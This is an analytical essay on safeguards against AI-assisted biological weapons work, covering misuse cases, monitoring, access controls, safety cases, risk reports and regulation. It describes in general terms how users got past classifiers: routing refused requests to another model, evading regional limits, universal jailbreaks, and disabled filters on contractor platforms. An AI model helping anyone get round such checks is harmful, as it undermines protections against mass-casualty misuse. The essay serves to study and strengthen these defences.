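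The bound can be misapplied even when D is zero, as it is for the four replies in the table. Each reply leaks 0.09 by itself, so the formula seems to limit the total to 0.35, but the real total is 2.77. The proof assumes that the attacker's belief before a reply is the average of the beliefs that might follow it. This assumption fails for the correct locker when every reply is true, because true replies keep raising the attacker's belief in it. The formula works if the developer adds up the leakage for every locker still in play. The first reply then leaks 8 × 0.087, or 0.69, and the four replies leak 2.77, which is exactly the limit the bound sets. A developer who measured only the leakage about the true answer would underestimate each reply's leakage by a factor of eight.

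To enforce a limit, Glukhov and colleagues propose a method adapted from survey research. The system gives the model's real reply with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where

t = ε / L,

and L is the most that any single exchange could leak on average. (If ε is larger than L, the system always gives the real reply.) Suppose L is 0.69 and the developer will accept a total leakage of 0.69 over 100 exchanges. Then ε is 0.0069 and t is 1%, so an honest user gets one real reply for every hundred questions.

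A better-designed mechanism could improve on this, but the researchers prove that any mechanism of this type also restricts honest users. The more a user's question overlaps with the forbidden one, the less they can learn. A historian might lose almost nothing, while a vaccine researcher could lose most of the model's usefulness.

The developer would also have to know what attackers already believe, how much the most revealing reply could leak, and how many questions one person can ask across all their accounts. Nobody can measure these things for a general assistant. The theory explains well why safe answers can add up to an unsafe system, but to address this, developers need information that isn't in the answers.

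### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Research, in broad terms | What Claude did | What the classifiers did |
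|---|---|---|
| Changing a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | Edited research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Experiments on a pathogen with pandemic potential | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How certain viral genes work | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
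| Designing medicines based on toxins | Helped build a database and design software | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped with design work and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

Anthropic found the virus-modification case in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. Anthropic investigated because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had arranged for a competitor's model to handle the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic gives less detail about how it found the other cases.

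None of the five involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The scientist working on the pathogen with pandemic potential used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical. Opus 5 wrote the grant application on viral genes, which is more worrying because Anthropic was diverting biology questions from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in August.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the virus-modification case, it also worked with partners to shut down the networks that had evaded its regional restrictions, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days, and the research continued.

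Anthropic couldn't determine the purpose of the work because each project had a plausible peaceful explanation. The viral gene study, for example, aimed to weaken a virus, but the same findings could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Scientists may not know the purpose themselves. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

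The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence than it first appears. They were in places where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, so they had to hide their location to use it, whatever they were working on. In the toxin redesign case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. That is more suspicious, but a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished results.

The classifiers in these cases blocked the kinds of content Anthropic had built them to block, and pushed one scientist onto weaker models. In the toxin cases they let most of the work through by design, because their purpose was to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both allow the benefits and prevent the harm when it can't identify the user's intent. The company wants to combine classifiers with checks on accounts and institutions, and to keep enough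 data to notice misuse.

Anthropic is the only source for these accounts, and it chose the cases for their interest, so they don't show how common such work is. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse.

### Looking across conversations

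A monitor that sees a person's questions together can detect a pattern that no single question reveals. Suppose one user in a million is planning a weapon, and a particular user asks questions that are each twice as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. After one question, the odds that this user is planning a weapon are about two in a million. Twenty questions multiply the original odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes them roughly even. If the same questions came through four accounts, five in each, the odds for each account would be about 1 in 31,000.

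Questions from real people aren't independent pieces of evidence, and a vaccine researcher might ask the same twenty questions. The result is a reason for a person to look more closely, as Anthropic's staff did with the grant application. Resellers make this harder by mixing many people's questions in one account. The account behind the viral gene application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

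A company can find these patterns only if it keeps some record of what people ask. Many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the answers. The platform in the virus-modification case used such a service to hide its content. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic changed its retention terms for these customers' use of certain models, including Fable. The change didn't affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

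Anthropic argued that it had to retain data from Mythos and Fable 5.1 to identify sophisticated misuse across multiple requests. Banks, law firms and healthcare providers objected that they couldn't use the models without breaking privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic then replaced the retention requirement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it says is as private as zero retention and still highly effective against misuse. If that is right, privacy and monitoring conflict much less than Anthropic had argued.

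The conflict affects individuals as well as companies. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, and scientists discuss unpublished work with them. A record of who asks about dangerous pathogens would help a government watch its scientists, or help a thief find someone with access to a laboratory.

### Checking who is asking

Identity checks give a developer information that a user can't make up in a prompt. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting sensitive knowledge into categories and setting a check for each. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. A moderately risky category might require proof of identity, which Wybitul estimates would cost less than $2 per user, and a high-risk category might require an existing biosafety certificate. When a classifier detected restricted knowledge in an answer, the system would look up the user's credentials.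 It could then give the answer, withhold it, or, in uncertain cases, give it and keep a more detailed record for review.

Under this proposal, someone trying to assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones would need credentials to get the sensitive pieces. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. However, the rule would cover nearly everything that some microbiologists ask.

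Wybitul also argues that a developer can reduce wrongful refusals without making the model less safe, by offering to verify users only for answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. This depends on how well the checks work, because every impostor who passes gets answers that nobody could get before.

Checking who may ask raises the threshold for refusal in the earlier calculation. Suppose one person in 100,000 who asks a question intends harm. If a check turns away 99% of these people and admits 90% of the honest ones, only about one in 9 million of those admitted intends harm. Refusing everyone who passes would then be worthwhile only if helping that one person did about 9 million times as much damage as turning away one scientist, compared with 100,000 times without the check.

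However, the few who pass may be the most dangerous, because a state weapons programme can employ real scientists with genuine certificates. Anthropic says the people in its five cases were working scientists, so a check of their profession alone would have admitted them. A developer also has to examine the institution and the project, both of which Anthropic found hard to judge.

### Trusted access for biologists

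Developers already run programmes of this kind. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for access to its main models for legitimate work in the life sciences. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They may use the programme only for the activities in the approved application, such as vaccine development or public health work.

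OpenAI's separate model for more advanced research, GPT-Rosalind, became available worldwide to eligible organisations in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Buying a subscription or joining an approved organisation's workspace doesn't automatically give someone access, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains. Anthropic's verification programme for Mythos is also open only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

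Each exemption gives attackers another way to get the information. Someone could lie on the application, steal an approved user's login, or misuse access they obtained honestly. If a programme had 1,000 organisations with 50 users each, and attackers compromised one account in 1,000 each year, they would gain 50 exempt accounts a year.

OpenAI's terms address all three risks. False information on the form is a breach of contract. OpenAI asks organisations to confirm on the form that they have ways to report misconduct, a named person who oversees the access, and controls against insiders, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. Organisations must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access, and OpenAI can suspend access at any time.

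These precautions are sensible, but they depend heavily on the organisation. A laboratory can say it has insider controls without having good ones, and someone who steals an account may need much less than 24 hours to get the answers. The developer can limit the damage by exempting each user only from the restrictions that interfere with their project. It can also withhold the most dangerous knowledge from everyone, as BioTIER recommends, so that even a stolen account doesn't give access to it.

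Much of the burden falls on legitimate researchers. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, researchers in biology and chemistry could then use only its Opus-class models, while the company worked with the US government on a programme for Mythos. The first participants had just enrolled. OpenAI also acknowledges, in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

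Verification helps large institutions most. A pharmaceutical company has lawyers to read the terms and security staff to oversee the accounts, while a small laboratory may have neither. Wybitul warns that some countries have no equivalent of the certificates a developer might require, and recommends that developers individually review applications from researchers in those countries. Individual review would be fairer, but impostors would have fewer documents to forge.

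### Giving each user less of the model

In the programmes above, developers mostly decide which answers a user may receive. They could also limit how much of the model's ability is available for each request. In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that each person or program gets only the access needed for its task. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply this principle to the calculations inside a language model.

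Their system has three parts. A monitor gathers information about the request, which could include the user's role and the risk of the subject. An allocator uses this to choose a privilege level, g. An enforcer then restricts the model's calculations to that level. To make this possible, the researchers replace large tables of weights in the model with sums of simpler pieces in a fixed order:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

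Each product of a column b and a row a is one piece. At the highest level, the model uses all the pieces and works much as it did before. At a lower level, it uses only the first g pieces, so it can't do some calculations. The researchers train the model at the full level and at randomly chosen lower ones, so that it still works when pieces are missing. Lowering the level is reversible, and one copy of the model can serve users with different levels of access.

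In a 1-billion-parameter model, lowering the level reduced accuracy on hard puzzles before easy ones. In a half-billion-parameter model, Rauba and colleagues lowered the level only in selected parts and were able to suppress performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects.

This could reduce leakage at its source. If the public version of a model can't use some of its knowledge of virology, each reply can leak less, however the user combines the replies. In the formula t = ε / L, a smaller L lets the system give more real replies for the same limit. But the model was tiny and the researchers suppressed whole subjects, as in Shilov and colleagues' experiment.

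The choice of privilege level also has to be secure. One of the allocators that Rauba and colleagues tested starts low and raises the level when the model is uncertain. On puzzles, this lowered the average level but required running the model more times. On a dangerous question, it could grant more access precisely because the restricted model was uncertain. A developer would need to set a maximum level for each user, and that maximum would be only as reliable as the identity check it depends on.

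Wybitul suggests a related design, so far untested, in which sensitive knowledge sits in separate modules and the system checks the user's credentials whenever a module switches on. An attacker who kept a module switched off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge inside it. This would work only if the rest of the model didn't contain the same knowledge, and Roland and colleagues achieved that separation only partly with their removable modules.

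Rauba and colleagues caution that prompts or further training may recover suppressed abilities, so their method doesn't guarantee safety. They also warn that a company could use the same controls for hidden censorship or to give some groups worse access than others. Users who are refused at least know that something is missing, whereas those who get a weaker answer may assume it is the best the model can do.

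## Arguing that the safeguards are good enough

All the safeguards described so far can fail, so a developer who wants to release a capable model has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers in railways and nuclear power make this kind of argument in a document called a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

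A safety case for a lift might have these parts:

- Claim: the lift can carry eight people with less than a stated chance of a fatal accident each year.
- Threat model: the ways it could hurt someone, such as a snapped cable or a door that opens between floors.
- Sub-claims: the brakes hold the cabin if the cable snaps, and the doors open only when the cabin is level with a floor.
- Evidence: test results and inspection records for each sub-claim.
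- Conditions for withdrawal: findings that would put the lift out of service, such as cable wear beyond a set limit.

Someone who doubts the conclusion can then point to the sub-claim they reject. Google DeepMind distinguishes an inability case, the argument that a model can't give dangerous help, from a control case, the argument that safeguards prevent misuse of a model that can. Developers who can no longer rule out that their models would help a novice need a control case. This is harder to maintain than a safety case for a lift, because attackers look for weaknesses in the safeguards.

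### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the model doesn't raise the expected harm from a class of risks above a threshold, T. It depends on three sub-claims:

- The only way the model could push the risk above T is by helping novices along one particular route. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
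- With the safeguards in place, the risk from that route stays below T.
- The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

To support the claim about risk, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get answers to them. The developer records how much time each tester spends on each additional answer. Testers keep their accounts even when they would normally be banned, because constant bans would disrupt the test. Instead, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account to the tester's recorded time. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes.

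This gives E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. If a novice would make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the same answers are equally useful in both cases, so

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q),

where p₀(t) and p₁(t) are the chances that an attempt lasting t days succeeds without and with safeguards. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by making attempts take longer. The yearly risk is

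a × D × ∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. Subtracting the risk that would exist with no AI model gives the model's uplift.

Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and makes 5 a day. The project takes 20 days without safeguards, and 60 if the safeguards add 40 days. If 40% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 60, the safeguards cut the number who get all the answers by three-quarters. But if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that takes two days to learn, the project takes 22 days and the safeguards deter almost nobody.

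Clymer and colleagues simulated an example of this kind of sudden failure. After a universal jailbreak appeared, the risk took three months to pass T, because attempts take time. A developer who promises to fix such problems or restrict access within a month would therefore act soon enough. The three-month figure depends on the inputs the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

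They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The red team measures E(r), but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the chances of success. The evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is also thin. It consists mainly of the developer's commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove them, and it doesn't cover the developer's own mistakes.

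### What Anthropic argued in May 2025

Anthropic published an argument of this kind, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), when it introduced its ASL-3 protections. The report had to show that the company met its own standard of being "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely ways a model could help people obtain and use CBRN weapons, and putting significant obstacles in their way.

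Anthropic rejected a requirement that safeguards be 100% effective. It argued that its policy already provided for repairing failures, and that the drawbacks of extreme restrictions could outweigh their benefits. It also set no numerical limit on risk, because there are no solid statistics from which to calculate one.

The threat model was an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and who would therefore want a universal jailbreak that doesn't spoil the answers. Anthropic predicted that jailbreaks of this quality would be publicly available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It offered several kinds of evidence:

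- In the public challenge on chemical weapons, the four people who answered all eight questions each needed an estimated 33 hours or more.
- The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.
- They also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had faced that bounty.
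- Training a classifier on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took one or two more, although deployment could take days.

The last result matters most, because the argument relies on quick repairs. The repair also raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The other results are weaker evidence because they come from replayed attacks or from classifiers that Anthropic never deployed.

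The predicted rate of one day in 5 to 10 would still give an attacker with a two-month project a working jailbreak on 6 to 12 days. Someone who saved their questions for those days would be delayed but not stopped. Anthropic also expected jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse, but developers can no longer count on that.

Anthropic listed the changes it would watch for, such as public jailbreaks, leaked logins and black-market prices above its own rewards. If one of them could materially weaken the argument, the company would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. It didn't specify how many jailbreaks or days would count as failure, and it described its possible responses as examples rather than commitments.

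### The February 2026 report, layer by layer

Anthropic now makes its case in a regular report on the whole company. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For Claude Sonnet 4 and other weaker models, it relied on inability. In the trial of weapons planning, Sonnet 4 raised scores to 1.7 times those of people with only the internet, well below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold. Opus 4 reached 2.53 times, and Anthropic protected it and its more capable successors with several layers of safeguards:

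| Layer | Position in February | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifiers | Screened prompts and answers | Some users had exemptions |
| Later review of conversations | Anthropic had made it a low priority | It hadn't led to enough useful action |
| Exemptions | Up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, a few hundred other users, and government users with US security clearances | Anthropic expected to grant more |
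| Bounty programme | Over 100 active testers a month, with rewards of up to $45,000 | Testers worked on eight fixed questions |
| Watching forums and black markets | Found no universal jailbreaks | Investigators may have missed the places that have them |
| Repairs | Fixed every known jailbreak except the most recent | Took longer than Anthropic had hoped |
| Security of the weights | Theft would be difficult for most attackers | Excludes sophisticated insiders and attackers with state backing |

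Anthropic's best evidence was that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, a better record than it had predicted. But slow repairs undermine the earlier argument, because an attacker who finds the same weakness as a bounty hunter can use it until Anthropic fixes it. Anthropic had also planned to review conversations as one way to notice jailbreaks in use. With less review, finding no jailbreaks is weaker evidence that there were none.

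### What changed in August

The next version, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), disclosed a failure that the February report had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and covered 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

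Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

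That conclusion is plausible, but the search had a gap. Anthropic says an attacker could probably have been hired by a vendor, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Sonnet 5 flagged 378 transcripts from red-teaming. If a random sample of 30 contained no misuse, the upper 95% confidence limit would still be about 35 cases in the full set. The search could also have missed misuse in conversations that Sonnet 5 didn't flag.

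Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. In safety-case terms, the sub-claim that the safeguards were in place was false. The same fault also removed the records that might have revealed this, so no condition for withdrawal could take effect.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new kinds of weapon from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give these attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but argues that they should need much stronger reasons, especially when a decision is pending.

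### An illustrative calculation

Neither of Anthropic's ratings for known weapons comes with a number. A simple estimate of the extra successful attacks per year is

attackers per year × chance of getting past the safeguards before being stopped × added chance of success.

The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works, and they are not estimates of the real risk.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
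|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 3% | 10% | 30% | 10 |
| Added chance of success | 0.003% | 0.1% | 3% | 1,000 |
| Extra successful attacks per year | 0.0000009 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1,000,000 |

The middle figures give one extra attack in a thousand years. If such an attack killed a million people, that would still average 1,000 deaths a year. The low figures give one extra attack in about a million years, and the high figures give nearly one a year.

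Doubling any input doubles the result, so most of the result's uncertainty comes from the input we know least about, which here is the added chance of success. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left the size of any benefit very uncertain, and its tasks only resembled part of the work. Red teaming measures the chance of getting past the safeguards, which is the least uncertain input in this example. Even if testers established that this chance was exactly 10%, the high result would still be 100,000 times the low one.

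In August, Anthropic made a similar estimate for new kinds of weapon. According to Mowshowitz, it gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each resulting weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches ten such attackers. Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, given the history of accidental releases, and that even 1 in 50 would make this a very important risk.

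Developers can also go wrong by multiplying the failure rates of separate layers. Suppose refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring each stop 90% of attackers. If their failures were independent, one attacker in 1,000 would get past all three.

But skilled attackers are more likely to get past every layer. Suppose 5% of attackers are experts who have a 90% chance of beating each one. For each layer still to stop 90% of attackers overall, the others must have about a 5.8% chance. The share who beat all three is then

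0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ ≈ 3.7%,

or 37 times the independent estimate. Nearly all of those who get through are experts, so the average performance of each layer hides the people who matter most.

Layers of safeguards give less protection when they share a fault. If 1% of attackers come through a route where every layer is off, at least 1% get through, however good the layers are elsewhere. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting disabled two layers, the classifiers and the logs. Layers can also complement each other, as Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier did, but a developer has to show this by testing them together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure their resilience.

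### What companies leave out

Anthropic publishes more of its argument than most companies do, but outsiders still can't check all of it. In May 2025 it kept the details of its threat models private, along with its explanation of how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms. In February it removed an entire threat scenario from the public version. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the August version lists ten controls against theft of the weights and redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six.

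Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full list of weaknesses would help attackers. But readers then have to trust the company's judgement where the argument is most likely to fail. That judgement may also come from very few people. MCNAIR estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 and new kinds of weapon, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

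The Next Web found that none of Anthropic's rivals had published a comparable account of gaps in their own safeguards. Anthropic also gave defenders early access to its Mythos model, which helped them find weak points, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* criticizes this as an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

Developers do have a template for reporting what their models can do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, a standard that sets out what outsiders need to know to review tests of chemical and biological ability. There is no agreed equivalent for judging safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations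 towards one:

1. Report how safeguards do on shared tests, with separate results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards for each major way of offering the model, instead of once per model.
4. Specify how safeguards must get stronger as uplift grows, even within one capability level.
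5. Report how the company reassesses its safeguards when it learns something new.
6. Give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever the company relaxes restrictions for those researchers.

Judging each deployment separately would address the kind of mistake Anthropic made, as long as the developer remembered to list its contractor platforms. Anthropic admits that in February it hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk.

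The recommendation about growing uplift addresses a gap in the current thresholds. A safeguard that was good enough for the first model to reach a threshold may not be good enough for a much more capable model that hasn't reached the next one. Anthropic has treated every leading model since Opus 4 as potentially able to help novices make known weapons, even though scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose during that time from 0.483 for Opus 4.6 to 0.58 for Mythos 5.1.

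GovAI says its recommendations aren't yet a complete method. It also outlines "safeguard levels", which would combine results for classifiers, access controls and monitoring into one rating for each type of attacker. A single rating would be easier to compare, but it would need to account for failures that the layers share. Otherwise, it would repeat the mistake of multiplying the layers' failure rates as if they were independent.

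### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, including adversarially, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

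Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess risks including CBRN weapons. They must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and make their safeguards sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That is close to a safety case, although the company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

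California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. Anthropic handles these duties in separate compliance documents, so its risk reports don't necessarily cover everything the law requires.

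None of these rules requires a worst-case guarantee. European law requires companies to assess and reduce risk, and California law mainly requires them to disclose their plans and follow them. A developer could comply with both while knowing that some prompts still produce forbidden answers, as long as it managed and reported the risk properly. A law could limit the chance of a forbidden answer, but regulators would first have to define which answers are forbidden and decide what counts as proof that a model meets the limit.

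### What outside evaluators need

An evaluator who can only use the public product can find jailbreaks, but can't easily tell how much they matter, because a model may give a poor answer either because its safeguards are good or because it lacks the knowledge. SecureBio therefore asks developers for access to two versions of the model before release. The first is as close as possible to the product, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and shows how hard it is to get a forbidden answer. The second has no safety filters or safety training, and shows what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards. These requests are part of how SecureBio meets AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

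To check a full safety case, evaluators also need to know where the safeguards run, who is exempt, how long repairs take and what the company has redacted. Testing the public version of Claude would not have revealed the gap on the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the draft section on misaligned AI behaviour. One criticism in the review was that part of the draft was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic called this fair. Someone with only the published report could not have checked it against that record.

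Outside reviewers need independence as much as access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a whole report but didn't for the August one. Evaluators also need to be free to publish conclusions the developer dislikes. SecureBio has released some of its assessments, including one of GPT-5.5, separately from the developers' reports.
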